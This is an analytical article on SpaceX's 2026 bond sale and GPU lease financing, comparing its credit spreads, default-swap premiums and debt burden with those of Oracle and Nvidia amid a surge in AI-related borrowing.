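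Oracle is a better comparison for SpaceX, because it also uses an established business to support a very expensive AI one. It made a record profit in its financial year but burned $23.7 billion in cash (Oracle, 2026). Its capital expenditure rose by 162% in a year, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Zacks, an investment-research firm, puts Oracle's borrowings at $129.5 billion, which appears to exclude leases.

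Some of Oracle's customers pay in advance for chips or supply their own, which reduces how much Oracle has to fund itself. Its net spending on long-lived assets was about $48 billion, according to MarketBeat (2026). For the next financial year, Oracle expected to spend up to $95 billion and recover up to $25 billion of that from customers, according to a Reuters analysis carried by Euronext. Even after those payments, its net spending would rise by almost half.

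### Whether profit or cash explains the spreads

Lenders do not appear to have looked mainly at profit. Oracle earned $17.0 billion in a year and SpaceX lost $4.9 billion, yet Oracle paid slightly more on its ten-year bonds. It sold them in February, when the BBB average was slightly lower, at a spread about 0.5 points above that average. SpaceX's spread was about 0.4 points above the average when it borrowed. The difference was larger by June, when Oracle's bond due in 2052 traded at a spread of 2.09 points and SpaceX sold bonds due four years later at 1.75.

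Nvidia was the strongest of the three companies on nearly every measure, so almost any theory of what lenders care about would predict that it paid the least. Only the comparison between SpaceX and Oracle can separate the effect of profit from the effects of cash flow and debt.

| Measure | SpaceX | Oracle | Which looks riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net profit or loss | −$4.9 billion | $17.0 billion | SpaceX |
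| Free cash flow | −$14.0 billion | −$23.7 billion | Oracle |
| Free cash flow as a share of revenue | −75% | −35% | SpaceX |
| Total debt | $38.4 billion | $129.5 billion | Oracle |
| Total debt divided by yearly EBITDA | 5.8 | about 3.5 | SpaceX |
| The same ratio by S&P's method | 0 | 3.6 | Oracle |
| S&P's forecast peak for that ratio | 1.2 | 4.4 | Oracle |

The 3.5 for Oracle is an estimate based on EBITDA of about $36.5 billion. That figure is Oracle's operating profit before share-based pay and certain other costs, plus $7.6 billion of depreciation. This is roughly how SpaceX defines EBITDA.

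Cash flow and debt explain the spreads better than profit does, but only on some measures. Oracle burned more cash and owed more in total, but SpaceX burned more relative to its sales and owed more relative to its earnings. SpaceX looks stronger under S&P's method mainly because of the cash it had just raised from shareholders. Its lower spread therefore makes most sense if bond investors also gave that cash a lot of weight.

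However, lenders seem to have considered how quickly SpaceX's cash would run out as well as how much it had. At the end of June, SpaceX had roughly $62 billion more cash than debt. Nvidia's cash and debt securities exceeded its debt by only about $42 billion in April, yet SpaceX paid almost three times Nvidia's ten-year spread. Nvidia's operations were adding to its cash, while SpaceX planned to spend its own.

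This comparison covers only two companies, and they differed in several other ways. Oracle had slightly lower ratings. It also relied heavily on one AI customer, OpenAI, and by February its shares had fallen by about half since the previous September. SpaceX's much higher market value gave it more room to raise money from shareholders if it got into trouble.

Investors also already owned a lot of Oracle's debt. In June, Oracle had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of investment-grade companies, more than any other company outside finance. Many funds limit how much they lend to one borrower, so Oracle had to find buyers who still had room for each new bond. No investor had reached a limit on SpaceX's bonds. Robert Schiffman of Bloomberg Intelligence said SpaceX gave investors a new borrower through which to spread their AI lending, according to The Next Web. Some of SpaceX's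 advantage over Oracle may have come from being new to these investors, and that part would shrink as it borrowed more.

### How Oracle's funding plans changed its spreads

Oracle's spreads moved twice in 2026 when the company explained how it would raise money. For weeks before its February bond sale, investors had been trading its debt like junk bonds, according to The Star's *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026). Oracle then announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half of it from shareholders, and would sell bonds only once.

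Oracle's existing ten-year bonds had traded at a spread of about 1.75 points. After the announcement, it sold new ones at 1.45 points, even though it was adding $25 billion of debt. Oracle was no more profitable than before, but lenders had learned that shareholders would pay for part of the building programme and that Oracle would not sell bonds again that year.

In June, Oracle repeated that it did not expect to issue more debt in 2026. It planned to raise about $40 billion during its next financial year, including $20 billion from selling shares. The next day, the spread on its bond due in 2041 narrowed by 0.15 percentage points to 2.00. Mark Clegg, a bond trader at Allspring Global Investments, said that ambiguity causes spreads to widen. Oracle's shares fell by as much as 13% the same day because it was spending more than shareholders had expected.

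SpaceX gave its lenders no such limit. If a promise to stop borrowing for a few months saved Oracle 0.15 points, then some of the 0.4 points that SpaceX paid above the BBB average was probably because lenders didn't know how much more it would borrow.

TwentyFour thought uncertainty about new debt, rather than Oracle's underlying finances, explained most of the weakness in Oracle's bonds before February. That now looks too generous to Oracle. On 9 July, S&P cut the company's rating to BBB-, one step above junk, citing the scale of its AI spending, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing-news site. S&P thought Oracle's yearly cash burn could grow to $42 billion, and the company's ten-year bonds were soon yielding about 6.5%, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. If Treasury yields were still near their June level, the bonds yielded about two percentage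 points more than Treasuries.

Lenders had therefore been charging Oracle more than a typical BBB borrower for at least five months before S&P lowered its rating. SpaceX's extra 0.4 points could likewise mean that some lenders expected its ratings to fall. But spreads often widen and no downgrade follows, and one case is not enough to tell how often lenders are right.

### What a spread implies about default

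A spread gives a rough probability of default. Suppose a lender puts $100 into the ten-year bonds of each of 1,000 companies like SpaceX. The spread of 1.40 points earns the lender $1,400 a year more than Treasury bonds would. If the lender loses $60 of the $100 each time a company defaults, about 23 defaults a year would wipe out the extra $1,400. The lender therefore does better than with Treasury bonds only if fewer than 2.3% of the companies default each year.

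In general:

yearly chance of default ≈ spread / share lost in default

For SpaceX, this gives 1.40% / 0.60 ≈ 2.3%. The next table applies the same formula to the other spreads, assuming the yearly chance stays constant for ten years.

| Ten-year bonds | Spread | Implied chance of default per year | Implied chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, June | 0.50 | 0.8% | 8% |
| BBB average, June | 1.00 | 1.7% | 15% |
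| SpaceX, June | 1.40 | 2.3% | 21% |
| Oracle, February | 1.45 | 2.4% | 22% |

These numbers are much too high to be what lenders expected. Hardly anyone could have believed that Nvidia had a one-in-twelve chance of defaulting within ten years. Historically, fewer than 1% of companies with ratings like Nvidia's have defaulted in that time. About 3% or 4% of companies rated BBB have, far below the 15% in the table.

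The formula treats the whole spread as payment for average losses, but lenders also charge for the risk that defaults will come when their other investments are losing money. Investors also accept a lower yield on Treasury bonds because they are easier to sell and to borrow against, which widens the spread of even the safest company. Part of a spread can also reflect the fear that more bonds will be issued, as Oracle's bonds showed.

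The 60% loss is also only a convention, and a single spread cannot separate the chance of a default from the size of the loss. If SpaceX pledged its most valuable assets to other lenders, the June bondholders might lose 80% in a default, and the same spread would imply a 1.75% yearly chance of default. If they lost only 40%, it would imply 3.5%.

Historical default rates allow a crude correction. BBB companies have defaulted about a quarter as often as the formula implies from their June spread. If the same were true of SpaceX, its chance of defaulting within ten years would be about 5%, not 21%. The true figure could be lower, because SpaceX's bonds were more exposed than most to a fall in AI stocks and lenders may have charged heavily for that. It could also be higher, because very few companies in the historical record planned to invest on this scale while making a loss.

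Comparing two spreads is more informative, because many of the costs unrelated to default apply to both bonds and roughly cancel out. SpaceX paid 0.40 points more than the BBB average. Even if that whole difference was compensation for default, lenders thought SpaceX was at most about 0.7 percentage points (0.40 / 0.60) more likely to fail in any one year than an ordinary BBB company.

That extra 0.40 points would protect a long-term holder against a modest number of defaults, but it would do little for anyone who might need to sell. If the spread on the ten-year bonds widened by just over 0.05 points, their price would fall by about 0.4%, cancelling a year of the extra interest.

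## Why the bonds fell after the sale

The spread on SpaceX's ten-year bonds widened by about 0.2 percentage points within three days of the sale. The resulting fall in price lost holders the equivalent of almost four years of the extra interest that SpaceX paid over an average BBB borrower. The longest bonds did worse. SpaceX sold its bonds due in 2056 at a spread of 1.75 points. A Bloomberg article of 26 June, carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), reported that one large dealer was quoting them at up to 2.03. Traders told Bloomberg they could not recall another recent sale whose spreads had widened so sharply.

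By late on Thursday 25 June, a day before they were due to pay for the bonds, buyers had lost about $305 million on paper, or 1.2% of the $25 billion. By Friday the loss was about $400 million, or 1.6%, by one estimate. Both figures measure the bonds against Treasuries, so they leave out changes in general interest rates. SpaceX lost nothing directly, because its coupons were fixed, but lenders could ask it for higher interest next time.

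The five-year bonds hardly moved. Connect CRE gives the figures for them in the table below.

| Bonds due | Spread at or near the sale | Spread days later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | about 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.06 |
| 2036 | 1.40 | just over 1.60 | 0.20 |
| 2056 | 1.75 | 2.01 to 2.03 | 0.26 to 0.28 |

### What a wider spread costs a bondholder

American corporate bonds normally pay half their coupon every six months. If such a bond trades at face value, a rise of one percentage point in its yield lowers its price by roughly this percentage:

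(1 − 1 / (1 + *y*/2)^(2*n*)) / *y*

Here *y* is the yield as a decimal and *n* is the number of years left. For SpaceX's 30-year bonds, with a yield of 6.65%:

(1 − 1 / 1.03325^60) / 0.0665 ≈ 12.9

A rise of 0.28 points therefore lowers the price by about 3.6% (0.28 × 12.9%). SpaceX sold $3.5 billion of these bonds, so their holders would lose roughly $127 million. A full price calculation gives $123 million, because each further rise in the yield lowers the price slightly less than the one before.

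The five-year bonds lose only 4.3% of their value for each percentage point their spread widens. Their spread widened by 0.06 points, which cost holders about $18 million, even though SpaceX had sold twice as many of them.

The same method can check the published totals. If the spread on all five tranches widened by 0.01 percentage points, holders would lose about $18 million. The published losses of $305 million and $400 million therefore imply that spreads widened by an average of about 0.17 and 0.22 percentage points, which fits the table reasonably well.

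### Whether the bonds traded like junk

On Friday 26 June, SpaceX's 20-year bonds traded at a spread of 1.93 percentage points and its 30-year bonds at 2.01. The average for BB-rated debt, the best grade of junk, was 1.67, according to Ice Data Services. Some headline writers concluded that investors were treating SpaceX as a junk borrower.

But the BB average covers mostly shorter debt, since few junk-rated companies can borrow for 30 years. Lenders usually charge a wider spread for a longer loan, as they did with SpaceX. Unless the BB average moved a lot that week, the spread on the 2056 bonds was already above it when they were sold, at 1.75 percentage points.

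The five-year bonds are closer in length to most junk debt, and at 1.12 points they were still more than half a point below the average. The ten-year bonds were almost level with it.

Oracle's long bonds are a better match for SpaceX's, since S&P rated both companies BBB that month. Oracle's bond due in 2052 had a spread of 2.09 points two weeks earlier, and Bloomberg noted that SpaceX's bonds were now trading more in line with Oracle's. SpaceX had lost most of its advantage over Oracle in three days, before borrowing any more. Investors seem to have gone from treating SpaceX as a mid-BBB borrower to treating it as one closer to the bottom of the BBB tier. Oracle's rating fell to the bottom of that tier two weeks later.

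### What changed between Tuesday and Friday

The fall in SpaceX's shares is a poor explanation for the drop in its bonds, which began after the shares had steadied. The shares fell 16% on Monday 22 June, but SpaceX priced the bonds on Tuesday, so their buyers already knew about the fall. The shares then barely moved. Lane reports that they closed on Friday at $153.23, well above the $135 that SpaceX had charged in its share sale. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, did count the fall in the shares among the causes of what he called a "perfect storm". The fall may have had a delayed effect on funds that were slow to reconsider.

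Doubts about SpaceX could explain Wednesday's fall only if Tuesday's price did not fully reflect them. Investors already knew about the cash burn and the company's dependence on Musk when they placed their orders, and Bloomberg reported no fresh news about the business.

It probably had not. Banks usually sell a new bond slightly below what they think it is worth, so that it rises a little when trading starts. Some hedge funds order popular new bonds to sell them within days for that small profit. Their orders make demand look stronger, which helps the banks cut the spread. But when these funds sell, they need long-term investors who will accept the lower spread, and some of those investors have already turned it down.

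Traders told Bloomberg that the moves looked like the work of such "fast-money" accounts. The spreads fit that explanation. The banks had cut the spreads on the ten- and 30-year bonds by a quarter of a percentage point as orders came in, and by Friday they had widened by nearly the same amount. Long-term holders seem to have wanted roughly the spreads that the banks first offered.

But the traders were inferring this from prices, and nobody has published a list of who sold. Bloomberg also said hedge funds may have been covering or hedging short positions, which are bets that a price will fall. Credit default swaps on SpaceX, which insure against a default, had begun trading actively that week. A fund that sells these swaps can protect itself by shorting the bonds, which adds to the selling even if the fund has no strong opinion of SpaceX.

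Trzcinka also blamed the enlarged sale. A fund that receives a third of the bonds it wanted may buy more once trading starts, which supports the price. By raising the sale from $20 billion to $25 billion, SpaceX satisfied some of that demand in advance. The extra $5 billion probably made the quick resales harder to absorb, but it is difficult to say by how much.

The wider market may have added to the loss on Friday, when technology shares fell after renewed selling of chipmakers and a report that OpenAI might postpone its own share sale. Friday's fall cannot explain the first $305 million, which buyers had already lost by Thursday night.

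### What Nvidia's and Alphabet's bonds can separate

Nvidia's business also depends on AI spending, so if investors had too much AI debt, the long bonds it sold in June should have weakened too. They did, but by less than SpaceX's. Their spreads had widened by 0.08 points since the sale, according to Bloomberg, or by 0.11 to 0.12 points, according to 鲍. Subtracting that from the widening in SpaceX's 30-year bonds leaves roughly 0.14 to 0.20 points specific to SpaceX.

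This subtraction works only if bad news for AI borrowers adds the same number of points to every company's spread, but wide spreads tend to move more than narrow ones, roughly in proportion to their size. Nvidia's 30-year spread started at 0.65 points and grew by between 12% and 18%, while SpaceX's started at 1.75 points and grew by 15% or 16%. In percentage terms, a problem common to all AI borrowers could account for nearly the whole fall.

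The proportional comparison makes SpaceX look somewhat too good, because Nvidia's bonds had been trading for more than a week and SpaceX's for only three days. The fall in SpaceX's bonds stands out mainly for its speed. Its size looks much less strange given how wide the original spread was.

Bloomberg also noted that spreads on the long bonds Alphabet sold in February had narrowed. This is weak evidence against the idea that investors were tired of all technology debt, because the narrowing took place over four months and does not show how Alphabet's bonds moved in the week SpaceX's fell.

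Comparing SpaceX's bonds with either company's cannot show how much of the fall came from quick resale and how much from doubt about SpaceX, since both would affect SpaceX alone. Later prices are more helpful, because the spread should narrow again once short-term owners have sold, if nothing else is wrong. By October the spread on SpaceX's 20-year bonds was 0.7 points wider than at the end of June, so quick resale can explain why the bonds fell so fast but not why they stayed down.

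### How much AI companies were borrowing

By the day of SpaceX's sale, American companies with investment-grade ratings had sold $175 billion of bonds in June, beating the June record of $169 billion set in 2020. By Wednesday the total was $180 billion, and SpaceX and Nvidia accounted for more than a quarter of it.

Investors also had reason to expect much more AI-related debt. Morgan Stanley counted $236 billion of it between January and late June, 357% more than in the same period of 2025. It forecast even more borrowing in the second half, for a full-year total of $570 billion.

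They did, though the later counts differ in what they include. Two of those in the table come from 董's *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！美国债市“挤爆了”，“集中度越来越高，最终都受AI周期影响*, and two from EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The Bank of England's estimate comes from Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

| Count or estimate | What it covers | Amount |
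|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, early October | Bonds for big cloud companies, data centres and AI infrastructure | at least $360 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, early October | AI-related debt worldwide | over $575 billion |
| EconoTimes, late November | AI-related debt | $599 billion |
| Federal Reserve, late November | Public deals and sales to large institutions, without some private placements | over $680 billion |
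| Bank of England, whole of 2026 | Bonds of the hyperscalers only | over $305 billion |

In October, total corporate bond sales passed a record set during the pandemic, according to *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026).

A large supply of bonds lowers their price only if buyers become harder to find. The best evidence that they did is from July. Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*, reports figures from Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, showing that orders for hyperscalers' bonds fell from nearly $5 for each dollar of bonds in February to below $2 in July. For all investment-grade bonds, orders fell by only about $0.50 for each dollar of bonds, so investors had not simply lost interest in company debt. Amazon had to offer an extra 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points of yield on its longest bonds that month to sell $25 billion.

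The companies asking investors for loans had also become weaker. 鲍 reports that the hyperscalers' debt rose from 0.9 to 1.8 times their yearly earnings in a little over two quarters. Part of what looks like the effect of a glut is therefore an ordinary response to higher risk.

For SpaceX, the supply of bonds is hard to separate from doubts about the company. JPMorgan estimated that SpaceX would raise $375 billion of debt between 2026 and 2030, equal to fifteen sales the size of June's. Investors who expected that much borrowing had reason to demand a wider spread even if other AI companies stopped borrowing.

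The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, focused more on how the borrowing connected lenders. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank put the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion and included SpaceX among them. That figure combines existing debt with leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment, and is not a forecast of losses.

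If these connections make AI borrowers likely to get into financial trouble at the same time, owning bonds from several of them protects investors less than it seems to. Steven Kohlenstein, a portfolio manager at T. Rowe Price, thought in October that bond prices might not fully reflect this.

### The bonds and default swaps from July to October

By mid-July, SpaceX's shares had fallen below $135 and were 45% below their peak. The bonds had also weakened further, and Ma said they were trading at levels comparable to junk. Chip shares had fallen after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheaper AI model that the company said outperformed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors feared that American AI companies would earn less than investors had hoped. It is more plausible that SpaceX's falling shares hurt its bonds in July than in June, because the two were now falling together,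 but the same fears could have caused both declines.

The cost of insuring SpaceX's bonds against default rose in the months after the sale. In June, the yearly premium on a five-year credit default swap was about 1.10% of the amount insured, or $110,000 on $10 million of bonds. By 8 October it had risen to a record 1.97%, or $197,000.

| Date in 2026 | Five-year default swap | Spread on the 2046 bonds |
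|---|---|---|
| June | about 1.10 | 1.93 (on the 26th) |
| Mid-September | about 1.5 | |
| Early October | about 1.81 | |
| 8 October | 1.97 | |
| 20 October | | 2.55 |
| 21 October | | 2.64 |

In June, the premium implied a 9% chance of default within five years, rising to 15% in October, on the usual assumption that lenders lose 60% in a default. Both figures overstate the risk, for the same reasons that bond spreads do. Oracle's swaps cost 2.61%, implying a chance of about 20%. Even Nvidia's implied more than 7%, though the company had far more cash than debt.

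Comparing SpaceX with Nvidia gives a rough idea of how much of the rise came from worries about AI in general. Nvidia's 7% chance of default corresponds to a swap premium of almost 0.9%. In June, its five-year bonds had paid a spread of 0.35 points. If its swaps cost about the same then, their premium had since risen by around half a point, compared with 0.87 points for SpaceX. So perhaps half or more of SpaceX's increase reflected a general fear about AI borrowers, and the rest reflected concerns about SpaceX itself.

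The premium on SpaceX's bonds rose from about 1.81% to 1.97% in a week when the company was seeking $40 billion to buy Nvidia chips. Oracle and the chip company Broadcom were arranging large deals at the same time, and 董 puts the total that AI companies were trying to raise at more than $150 billion. SpaceX eventually paid up to 8.75% interest on its share. Hoffman attributes the increase since June to fears about AI.

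Some of that increase came from higher Treasury yields. The 30-year Treasury yielded about 4.9% when SpaceX sold its bonds and around 5.7% in early October. The Bank of England linked higher yields around the world to energy prices, conflict in the Middle East and concern about government debt, and thought AI investment might also be pushing yields up.

At a spread of 2.64 points over a Treasury yield of about 5.7%, SpaceX's 20-year bonds would yield around 8.3% and trade at about $83 per $100 of face value. Investors who had to sell all $2.5 billion of these bonds at that price would lose more than $400 million, as much as buyers had lost on all five tranches by 26 June. Roughly half of the sellers' loss would come from higher Treasury yields, which would hit any bond of the same maturity.

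The rise in the spread on 21 October is better evidence of how lenders judged SpaceX. The company had just reported results that beat analysts' forecasts, which would normally reassure lenders. But it had also said that it was investing heavily, which suggested more borrowing, and that prospect outweighed the good results. The spread on the 2046 bonds widened by 0.09 points during the day, according to a report by the Chinese news service Cailian Press, carried by Eastmoney.

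## Whether SpaceX's earnings can carry its debt

In June, lenders had to guess how soon SpaceX's AI business would bring in money. They got their first evidence from the accounts for the three months to 30 September 2026. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.8 billion, its first as a public company, on revenue of $14.6 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Analysts had expected revenue of about $12.9 billion. But SpaceX also spent nearly as much on long-lived assets that quarter as in all of 2025. Four days after publishing the results on 20 October, it committed to a chip lease larger than all of its existing debt.

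### Profit and cash from July to September

The capital expenditure, cash and debt figures in the right-hand column come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026). The two figures marked "about" are estimates.

| $ billion | January to March 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| AI revenue | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.9 | 2.8 |
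| Net profit or loss | −4.3 | 4.4 |
| Cash from operations | 1.0 | about 10 |
| Capital expenditure | 10.1 | 19.6 |
| Free cash flow | −9.1 | about −10 |
| Cash and short-term securities at the end | 23.7 | 89.9 |
| Debt at the end | 29.1 | 38.0 |

The estimates come from changes in SpaceX's cash and debt. Its cash and securities fell from about $100 billion at the end of June to $89.9 billion, and its debt fell by about $0.4 billion. SpaceX therefore spent roughly $10 billion more than it took in. Since it spent $19.6 billion on long-lived assets, its operations must have brought in about $10 billion. If it also paid cash for acquisitions or radio licences that quarter, its operations brought in more, and its free cash flow was less negative, than estimated.

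SpaceX's net profit was $1.6 billion higher than its operating profit, even though interest and tax normally make it lower. Interest explains only a little of the gap. At around 4% a year, SpaceX's savings would have earned roughly $0.9 billion in the quarter, while its bonds and chip leases cost about $0.75 billion. The other $1.4 billion or so must have come from items outside its daily business, such as gains on investments or a tax benefit. SpaceX can't count on such items every quarter, so operating profit is the better guide to what it can pay lenders.

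The AI business probably contributed to that operating profit. Connectivity made $2.37 billion, leaving about $0.4 billion for rockets and AI together. If the rocket business lost about as much in the third quarter as the $0.66 billion it lost in the first, the AI business made roughly $1 billion, after losing $2.5 billion in the first quarter.

### Where the AI revenue came from

Revenue at SpaceX's AI business, which the company now calls "Super Intelligence", rose from $2.6 billion in the second quarter to $7.6 billion in the third, overtaking Connectivity's $5.25 billion. Gerut says the revenue comes from leasing computing capacity to other AI developers and from Grok, X, and Cursor, an AI tool for programmers that SpaceX has bought.

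Anthropic was probably the largest single customer. At the contract rate of $1.25 billion a month, it would have paid $3.75 billion for the quarter, half of the AI business's revenue and about a quarter of the whole company's. Anthropic was not yet a customer in the first quarter. Quarterly AI revenue has since grown by $6.7 billion, so Cursor, Grok and other tenants, including the AI start-up Reflection, would account for about $3 billion of the increase.

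The Cursor part of this growth is weak evidence of demand for Grok or for SpaceX's data centres, because Cursor's customers were already paying Cursor before SpaceX bought it.

Google's payments of $920 million a month should add $2.8 billion a quarter to revenue from October. They cover the use of 110,000 Nvidia processors, according to *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power* (Popa, 2026). If the AI business's other revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic and Google, which both compete with Grok, would together supply 63% of the business's revenue.

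### How easily the customers could leave

In June, the 90-day exit clauses in Anthropic's and Google's contracts looked like the biggest weakness in the case for lending. Without an early exit, the contracts could run until mid-2029.

The short notice is less alarming given the price Google pays, about $8,400 a month for each processor, or $100,000 a year. Judging by SpaceX's past spending, 110,000 processors and the data centre around them would cost a little over $5 billion, which Google would pay in six months. This cost estimate is very rough, but even if the true figure were twice as high, Google's rent would nearly cover it if Google left after a year, not counting electricity and staff.

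But rents this high probably reflect a shortage of chips, and SpaceX's rivals are building data centres as fast as they can. The rent SpaceX can charge from 2027 to 2032 matters most to lenders, because that is when it will be paying for its next, much larger batch of chips. It has no published fixed-price contracts for most of those years.

According to Popa, Musk said in late November that Google wanted to rent more. That is consistent with the high price, though his statement does not commit Google to renting more.

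### The chip lease

In early October, SpaceX began looking for about $40 billion to buy Nvidia chips. Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips*, placed the company between mature technology giants such as Google and Meta and start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors, citing the *Financial Times*, the first reported plan was for roughly $10 billion of bank loans and $30 billion of investment-grade debt. Apollo, a large private investment firm, would lead the lenders.

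SpaceX signed a binding commitment on 24 October to a GPU finance lease of about $40 billion with an Apollo-managed entity (secwatch.observer, *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity*, 2026). The deal had grown by the time SpaceX signed the final lease on 1 December, agreeing to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs (Second Order by TKN, *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs*, 2026).

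| | October commitment | December lease |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the equipment | | up to $51.3 billion |
| Amount borrowed | about $40 billion | about $43.6 billion |
| SpaceX's payment in advance | none | 15%, or about $7.7 billion |
| Share of the debt repaid each quarter | one-twentieth | one-nineteenth |
| Interest rate | not yet set | about 8.28% on average |

Faisal (2026) writes in *SpaceX Signs $51.3 Billion GPU Lease With Apollo* that the price had risen by a quarter since the first announcement, but that figure compares the cost of the equipment in December with the amount borrowed in October. The borrowing grew by about 9%.

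SpaceX borrows the money through Saturn Funding Trust, a company set up for the purpose. The trust sells debt to investors and uses the money to buy Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's next generation. Before the trust buys each batch, SpaceX pays 15% of its cost. The trust then rents the batch to SpaceX for about five years and passes the rent on to its investors as interest and repayments. Once SpaceX has paid everything, it can buy the chips for a token sum. Deliveries should begin in the first half of 2027, and the rent on each batch starts when it arrives.

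Apollo and Goldman Sachs announced on 20 November that they had priced about $44 billion of this debt. They had increased the amount because of strong demand, and Goldman Sachs's investment arm, BlackRock and clients of the investment firm KKR had promised early to buy some of it (Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026)). About $32 billion of the total was sold as bonds in three parts, according to 财联社's *华尔街官宣迄今最大GPU租赁融资，就算是SpaceX也得支付“AI溢价* (2026), although reporters had described the October plan as private credit.

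If SpaceX stopped paying, the trust, which owns the chips, could rent or sell them to protect the investors. SpaceX must also pay the rent even if the chips break or nobody wants to use them, an obligation lawyers call "come hell or high water". The 15% paid in advance cushions the investors against a fall in the chips' value. 财联社 reports that lenders tried during the negotiations to stop SpaceX from launching the chips into space, where they would be hard to repossess. SpaceX says it will use them on the ground.

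The effect on the June bondholders is mixed. SpaceX did not pledge any existing satellites or data centres, and the new chips may earn more than they cost. But up to $7.7 billion of the cash that was available to repay the June bonds will go into equipment that the bondholders cannot claim while the trust owns it. SpaceX must also now make a large fixed payment every quarter for about five years, whatever its income.

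The structure would probably keep only the trust's own bonds off SpaceX's balance sheet, although EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs and Apollo to Lead SpaceX’s Proposed $40.2 Billion Financing* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the broader claim that it would keep the debt off. An option to buy leased equipment for almost nothing normally makes a contract a "finance lease", which American accounting rules treat much like a loan, so SpaceX will probably have to record the rent it owes as debt. Rating agencies usually count such leases as debt anyway.

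### What the borrowing finally cost

The rates in press reports changed several times while SpaceX was negotiating. *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) gave the expected rates on 22 October, and Hoffman reported a higher maximum four days later. These rates were not final.

| Date in 2026 | Part of the debt | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October | Safer part, expected | about 7.75% |
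| 22 October | Lowest-rated part, expected | about 8.3% |
| 26 October | Most expensive part | up to 8.75% |
| 19 November | $4.37 billion of Class A-2 notes | 7.666% |
| 19 November | $25.2 billion of Class A-3 notes | 8.259% |
| 4 December | Average rate in the lease | about 8.28% |

The 8.28% figure is the most useful because it is the rate SpaceX itself pays. Investors charged more than Semafor's sources had expected in October. The largest part by far of the senior debt, which investors expect to be repaid first, cost 8.26%, close to the rate expected a month earlier for the riskiest part.

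The published rates also allow a rough check on the 8.75%. The two classes of notes in the table total $29.6 billion at an average of 8.17%, so the remaining $14 billion must average about 8.5% for the whole $43.6 billion to average 8.28%. If that remainder includes some lower-rate senior debt, a top rate of 8.75% is quite plausible, and it could be a little higher.

### Why 8.75% is hard to compare with 6.65%

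The 8.75% rate was for the riskiest slice of a trust's debt, which depends on chips and runs for about five years. The 6.65% rate, the highest in SpaceX's June sale, was for an ordinary 30-year SpaceX bond. Treasury yields also rose between the two deals. These differences may explain some of the gap of about two percentage points, which Hoffman attributed to fears about AI.

A better comparison is between two sets of debt due in 2031. Each Treasury yield below is the debt's yield minus its spread.

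| Percentage points | SpaceX bonds, June | Class A-2 notes, November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 5.35 | 7.67 | 2.32 |
| Treasury yield | 4.25 | 4.77 | 0.52 |
| Spread | 1.10 | 2.90 | 1.80 |

Hoffman's comparison gives roughly the right answer, but for the wrong reasons. The cost of borrowing on debt of similar length rose by 2.3 percentage points. Only half a point of that came from higher Treasury yields, and the rest came from lenders wanting a far wider spread than in June.

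Even so, the 1.8 points reflect more than a loss of faith in SpaceX. The yearly cost of insuring the company's debt for five years rose by 0.87 points between June and 8 October, so perhaps half of the wider spread was for SpaceX itself. The other half would then compensate lenders for an unfamiliar structure and for chips whose value in 2030 is unknown. In early December CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, priced a $4.3 billion loan secured on chips at 3.00 points above SOFR, according to Second Order by TKN. That loan has a floating rate, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that lenders were charging a lot for chip debt in general.

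The June sale may have made the chip lease more expensive. Davis Hebert of CreditSights said some clients were sceptical of the new deal because they had lost money on the June bonds, and that the higher spread was meant to attract traditional investors, according to 财联社. The quarter-point cut in spreads during the June sale saved SpaceX at most $62.5 million a year. If investors' losses on those bonds added 0.15 percentage points to the cost of the chip lease, SpaceX would pay about that much more in the lease's first year.

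### Interest and repayments against earnings

Suppose that SpaceX takes all the chips at once and rents them for a full year. It repays one-nineteenth of the $43.6 billion each quarter, so the interest falls as it goes:

43.6 × (8.28% / 4) × (1 + 18/19 + 17/19 + 16/19) ≈ 3.3

| $ billion in the first full year | Interest | Repayment of debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June bonds | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
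| Chip lease | 3.3 | 9.2 | 12.5 |
| **Both** | **4.8** | **9.2** | **14.0** |

The lease will cost SpaceX more than eight times as much a year as the June bonds, mainly because SpaceX must repay it within five years. The older chip leases from Valor, which amounted to $12.9 billion in September, will bring the total to about $17 billion to $18 billion a year.

SpaceX's third-quarter operating profit was $11.2 billion at an annual rate, which would cover the interest on both borrowings 2.3 times but would not cover the repayments as well. Operating profit is too strict a test of whether SpaceX can make the repayments, however, because it is measured after depreciation, which uses no cash. Operations brought in cash at a rate of roughly $40 billion a year, almost three times the $14.0 billion due.

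But SpaceX was spending all of that cash and more on new equipment. Its free cash flow was about minus $40 billion a year, so it could pay lenders only from its savings or by borrowing again. Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, expected capital expenditure of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter alone. If operations brought in $13 billion that quarter, including Google's first payments, SpaceX would burn cash faster, using up $22 billion to $27 billion in three months and ending the year with around $65 billion.

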